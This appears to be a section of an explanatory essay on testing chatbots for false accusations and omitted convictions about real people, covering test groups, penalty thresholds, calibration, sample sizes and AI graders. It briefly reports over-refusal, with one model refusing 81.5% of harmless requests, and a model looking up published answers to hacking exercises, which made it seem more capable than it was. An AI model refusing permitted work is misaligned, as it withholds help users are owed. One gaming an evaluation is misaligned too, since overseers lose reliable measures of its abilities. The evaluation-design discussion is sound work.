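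The company should also tell the customer who received the false answer that it was wrong. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Unlike a newspaper, which can't find everyone who read an old article, a chatbot company often has the conversation on file. It could add a note to the customer's chat saying that the answer about X was wrong, without telling X who had asked.

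## How to test a model on this task

The company that corrected its chatbot's answer about X, the contractor, could test the fix by asking the chatbot more questions about X. A developer releasing a new model has to test it on many kinds of people before anyone complains, and has to check for both false accusations and omitted convictions in the same test. The closest published tests measure either one of these failures or factual errors of every kind.

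### What existing tests measure

Before the October 2026 release of Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues tested the models with a nonexistent lawsuit in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian (*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, 2026). The models almost always rejected it except in Serbian, which the testers had chosen because it has little training text and a different alphabet.

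The check was part of a manual review that could have blocked the release. The developers decided that the Serbian result did not justify blocking it, partly because the models did better than other common open models. They gave no counts, so "almost always" could mean 95% of the time or 99.9%.

A model could also pass this check by refusing to describe anybody. In a separate test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after its first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% by the end. Some of those requests deserved a refusal and the test wasn't about people, but the increase in refusals would look like an improvement if a defamation check were the only test. The smaller model also declined 87.1% of questions about made-up things, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. A test that uses only invented names would have missed that it still got 71.5% of short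 questions about real things wrong, hardly better than before.

PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, with answers from public information. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, a safety report from February 2025, mentions 18 categories of facts. Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a blog post from that April, could find no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether any category covers crime. These are some of the scores OpenAI published in 2025:

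| Published | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| February | o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% |
| February | deep research (searches the web) | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| April | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| April | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| April | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| August | o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |
| August | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
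| August | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |

The last column is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined to answer, and it explains much of the difference in error counts. In April, o3 gave about twice as many wrong answers as o1 but also more right ones, which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. In February, o3-mini made fewer errors than o1 but answered barely a third of the questions.

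The August figures, from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), appear to be the latest. Between April and August, o4-mini's error rate fell by 12 percentage points while its share of right answers barely changed. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of its models, so the model or the test may have changed. The test's answer key also had errors. Deep research sometimes correctly listed more children for a well-known person than the key did.

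OpenAI's recent system cards measure factual errors in other ways. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) uses three kinds of difficult conversations: those full of facts, those in which users had reported errors, and those on medical, legal or financial topics. The stronger model's error rates were about 60% lower than its predecessor's, but none of the three sets is specifically about people. The hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) does not include PersonQA either. It does measure whether the new model repeats the exact error a user reported, which would suit defamation complaints very well.

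In the older system cards, the tests specifically about real people mostly cover privacy. OpenAI's deep research followed the company's rules on personal data in 96% of 55 handwritten test cases and 98% of 200 synthetic ones. Other tests check whether models refuse to identify people from photos. None of these tests measure whether a model describes someone's part in a crime correctly, so a model that passes them all could still call a witness a murderer.

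### Whom to ask about, and how

A test of this task needs at least seven groups of people, because each can expose a different mistake:

| Person | What a good answer does | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Private, no record | Describes their work, or admits to knowing nothing | An invented crime |
| Shares a name with an offender | Keeps the two apart, or asks which one the user means | Conflation |
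| Witness or victim | Gives their actual part in the case, if it belongs | Role confusion |
| Charged, awaiting trial | Dates the charge and makes clear there is no verdict | "Convicted", or a false "no" to a direct question |
| Acquitted | Gives the acquittal with any mention of the charge | A charge without its outcome |
| Convicted of something relevant | Names the offence and the outcome | Omission, or a softer word |
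| Private, with an old minor conviction | Leaves it out of "Who is X?" | Needless disclosure |

The test should pair each convicted person with someone who has the same trade, region and level of fame but no criminal record. Otherwise a model that describes every building contractor as suspect could score well on contractors. Comparing the model's descriptions of invented people who differ only in gender or race would show whether it describes the same offence differently.

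For each person, the developer should list what an answer must, may and must not include, along with the person's legal status, its date and a source. This takes more work than treating whatever most models mention as correct, but it can catch omissions that all the models share. When people share a name, the grader should check each claim against the right person's page, as D-FActScore does.

The test should include a neutral question ("Who is X?"), a direct one ("Has X ever been convicted?") and two leading ones. The first leading question, "Why did X go to prison?", tests whether the model will invent a crime, and the second, "X has never been in trouble, right?", tests whether it will leave out a real one. Developers worried about lawsuits can easily forget the second, because they will think first of questions that invite an accusation.

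Testers should ask every question in several languages, including at least one with little training text. Native speakers should check the legal terms, since mistranslating "charged" would make the test itself wrong.

The developer should also run every test with search on and off. On a general test of short questions, o3 got 51% wrong without web access, but OpenAI later reported an error rate of 4.6% with it. A developer that tests only with search on won't know how the model behaves when search fails. For the main test, the model should search a saved copy of the web, so that every model sees the same pages and the correct answers don't change during the test.

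### Protecting the people in the test

A list that matches people with old convictions to questions about their crimes could harm them badly if it leaked. In Europe, the restrictions on criminal data may also apply to compiling the list. The simplest protection is to invent the people. For example, a developer can write court records and news reports about a fictional contractor and add them to the saved copy of the web, so that a wrong answer can't harm a real person.

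But invented people can't show what a model learned about real people in training, so the test also needs some real ones. For charges and verdicts, the developer can mostly use public figures whose cases were widely covered in newspapers. Private people with no record should be volunteers who know that the model may accuse them of something terrible. For old minor convictions, invented people are nearly always good enough.

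Leading questions need particular care, because "Why did X go to prison?" is a false accusation when X is a volunteer who has never been to prison. The developer should keep these questions away from public search engines, delete the answers after grading, and keep both out of training text. It can publish the method, the invented cases and the totals, and let outside auditors see the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Xu and colleagues offer their manual review on request instead of publishing it.

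Keeping the answer key about convictions secret also stops a model from looking it up. OpenAI found that its deep research model could look up published solutions to hacking exercises, which made it seem more capable than it was.

### Why one accuracy score hides the difference

Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 people. Half have a relevant conviction, and half have never faced an accusation.

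| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions omitted, out of 500 | 10 | 90 |
| False accusations, out of 500 | 90 | 10 |
| Right answers, out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Model A's descriptions are too accusatory and Model B's omit too much, but the two models have the same accuracy. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about two real OpenAI models. The one that gave far more wrong answers had slightly higher accuracy because the other left 52% of the questions unanswered.

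The share of people with convictions also affects the results. If only one person in 20 had a relevant conviction, a million questions would produce about 171,000 false accusations from Model A and 19,000 from Model B. A third model that never mentioned a crime would be right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for Model A, but it would omit every conviction. A developer should therefore publish the rates of false accusation and omission separately, and count refusals separately from both.

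To choose between the models, the developer also has to decide how much worse a false accusation is than an omission. The developer can give 1 penalty point for each omission and *c* points for each false accusation. With *c* = 20, Model A's 90 false accusations and 10 omissions total 90 × 20 + 10 = 1,810 points, while Model B's 10 false accusations and 90 omissions total 10 × 20 + 90 = 290. With *c* = 1, both models total 100. Ranking them by accuracy is equivalent to setting *c* = 1, which treats inventing a murder as no worse than leaving one out.

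### How sure a model should be

The same costs tell a model when to state a damaging fact. Suppose the fact belongs in the answer if it is true, and the probability that it is true is *p*. Stating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because it may be false. Leaving it out has an expected cost of *p*, because it may be true. Stating it is better when

$$(1-p)\,c < p, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

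The threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, for *c* = 20, and 99% for *c* = 99. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule uses the same calculation in reverse to get the penalty from the required confidence.

No experiment can determine *c*, because a false accusation harms the accused person, while an omission harms users and victims. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Using his ratio for *c* gives a threshold of 91%, though he was writing about criminal punishment, not chatbot answers. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, also penalises invented information more heavily than missing information. Most of the models that invented least still scored lower overall because they left so much out.

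The value of *c* should depend on the case. A value of 20 seems too low for accusing a private person of murder, since at the threshold about one such accusation in 21 would be false. It may be too high for reporting a minor regulatory fine against a large company's chief executive. Developers should publish the values they choose so that people who disagree can object.

A model below the threshold can still search for the court record, which often settles the question, or tell a user who asked directly that it couldn't confirm a report.

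#### Why confidence must be calibrated

The threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that statements it makes with 95% confidence are true about 95% of the time. Suppose a model is 97% confident in each of 100 accusations, but only 80 are true. It will state them all, and with *c* = 20 the 20 false ones result in a penalty of 400. Omitting all 100 would have resulted in a penalty of 80.

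*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that give false answers with high certainty even though they can give the right one. To check calibration, a developer can group the test answers by confidence and measure what share of each group is true. The developer should do this separately for accusations and for private people, since a model that is well calibrated on capital cities may be overconfident about verdicts. If only 80% of the answers given with 97% confidence are true, the developer can adjust the confidence figure before applying the threshold.

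### How many trials are enough

A test with no false accusations doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Setting (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that *n* independent trials all miss a failure with rate *r*, to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test still allows at 95% confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials with no false accusation | Highest rate still allowed | False accusations in a million similar queries |
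|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

A test of 300 answers is enough to reject a very bad model. But even if none of them contains a false accusation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). That would be 10,000 false accusations per million queries, which would be a disaster for a popular chatbot. Two failures in 3,000 trials would still allow a rate of about 0.2%.

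The trials also have to be independent, and forty questions about the same person are not. If a model has learned nothing false about a volunteer, it will probably pass most of them, whatever the wording. When each person gets *m* questions and the correlation between their results is ρ, *n* answers are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take a test with 50 people in each of the seven groups, four questions, five languages, and search on and off. Each person gets 40 questions, so the 50 people with no record produce 2,000 answers. If ρ is 0.2, those are worth only about 227 independent trials, and a clean result allows a rate of 1.3% instead of 0.15%. Asking 2,000 people one question each would reveal much more about false accusations, though finding that many volunteers would be hard.

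An overall rate can also hide a bad result in one language. Suppose a model falsely accuses people in 2% of Serbian answers and never in the other four languages. The average across the five languages is 0.4%, a fifth of the Serbian rate.

Running more trials doesn't show how a model would answer questions that nobody thought to include in the test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made no attacks in a test with planted opportunities to cheat at hacking exercises, but OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this result does not show that the model would respect every boundary in the real world. Users will also ask a different mix of questions from the one in the test, so the developer should weight the results by how often people ask each kind.

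### Can an AI grade the answers?

Together, all seven groups would produce 14,000 answers, too many for lawyers to read, so developers will use another model to grade them. Model graders make many mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI checker raised 606 flags. An audit found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's errors. Most of the others involved a different source or version of the guidelines. Similarly, a grader with an old newspaper report could mark an answer wrong for correctly reporting an acquittal.

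Repeated flags were more reliable but still often wrong. Items that the checker flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real hallucinations 56.4% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one arm.

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 answers out of 10,000 contain a false accusation, and the grader catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the good answers. It will raise about 109 flags, only nine of them correct. A developer that published the raw flag rate would overstate the problem about elevenfold.

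The instructions given to a grader can also cause it to miss omissions. One prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tells the grader to pass an incomplete answer as long as the source supports what it contains. This is sensible for finding invented facts, but it would also pass an answer that describes X only as an experienced restorer of old houses and omits the accusation or conviction. The grader needs a list of the facts that must appear and a separate question about each.

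The test also needs a rule for hedged guesses. The grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) count any specific guess as a hallucination, even if it starts with "I am not sure". That rule suits invented crimes, because "I'm not certain, but X may have gone to prison" still accuses X. But it would be wrong to apply it to a careful report of a real charge whose outcome the model couldn't find.

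Asking a grader narrow questions is safer than asking it to apply all the rules at once. Even the best model Zhang and colleagues tested usually failed to find every broken rule when some rules had exceptions. Their test can also be run one rule at a time, which suits questions such as "Does the answer state that a court convicted X of fraud?"

Before trusting a grader, the developer should plant errors in good answers and count how many the grader catches. The developer can change "acquitted" to "convicted", turn a witness into a defendant, or delete a conviction. Small changes like these matter because two-thirds of the real hallucinations in the cardiology audit were wrong thresholds or misstated recommendations rather than inventions.

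Comparing two graders is useful but provides weaker evidence. When Xu and colleagues used a second judge on their hallucination tests, the rates changed by at most two points, but both judges could make the same mistake. *Reasoning's Razor* warns that letting a detector reason before it answers can raise its overall accuracy while making it miss more real failures at critical settings.

People should therefore read every flagged accusation and a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. These readers should not know which model wrote an answer, and a lawyer from the relevant country should decide disputed cases. If they read 300 passed answers and find no false accusations, up to 1% of the answers the grader passes could still contain one.
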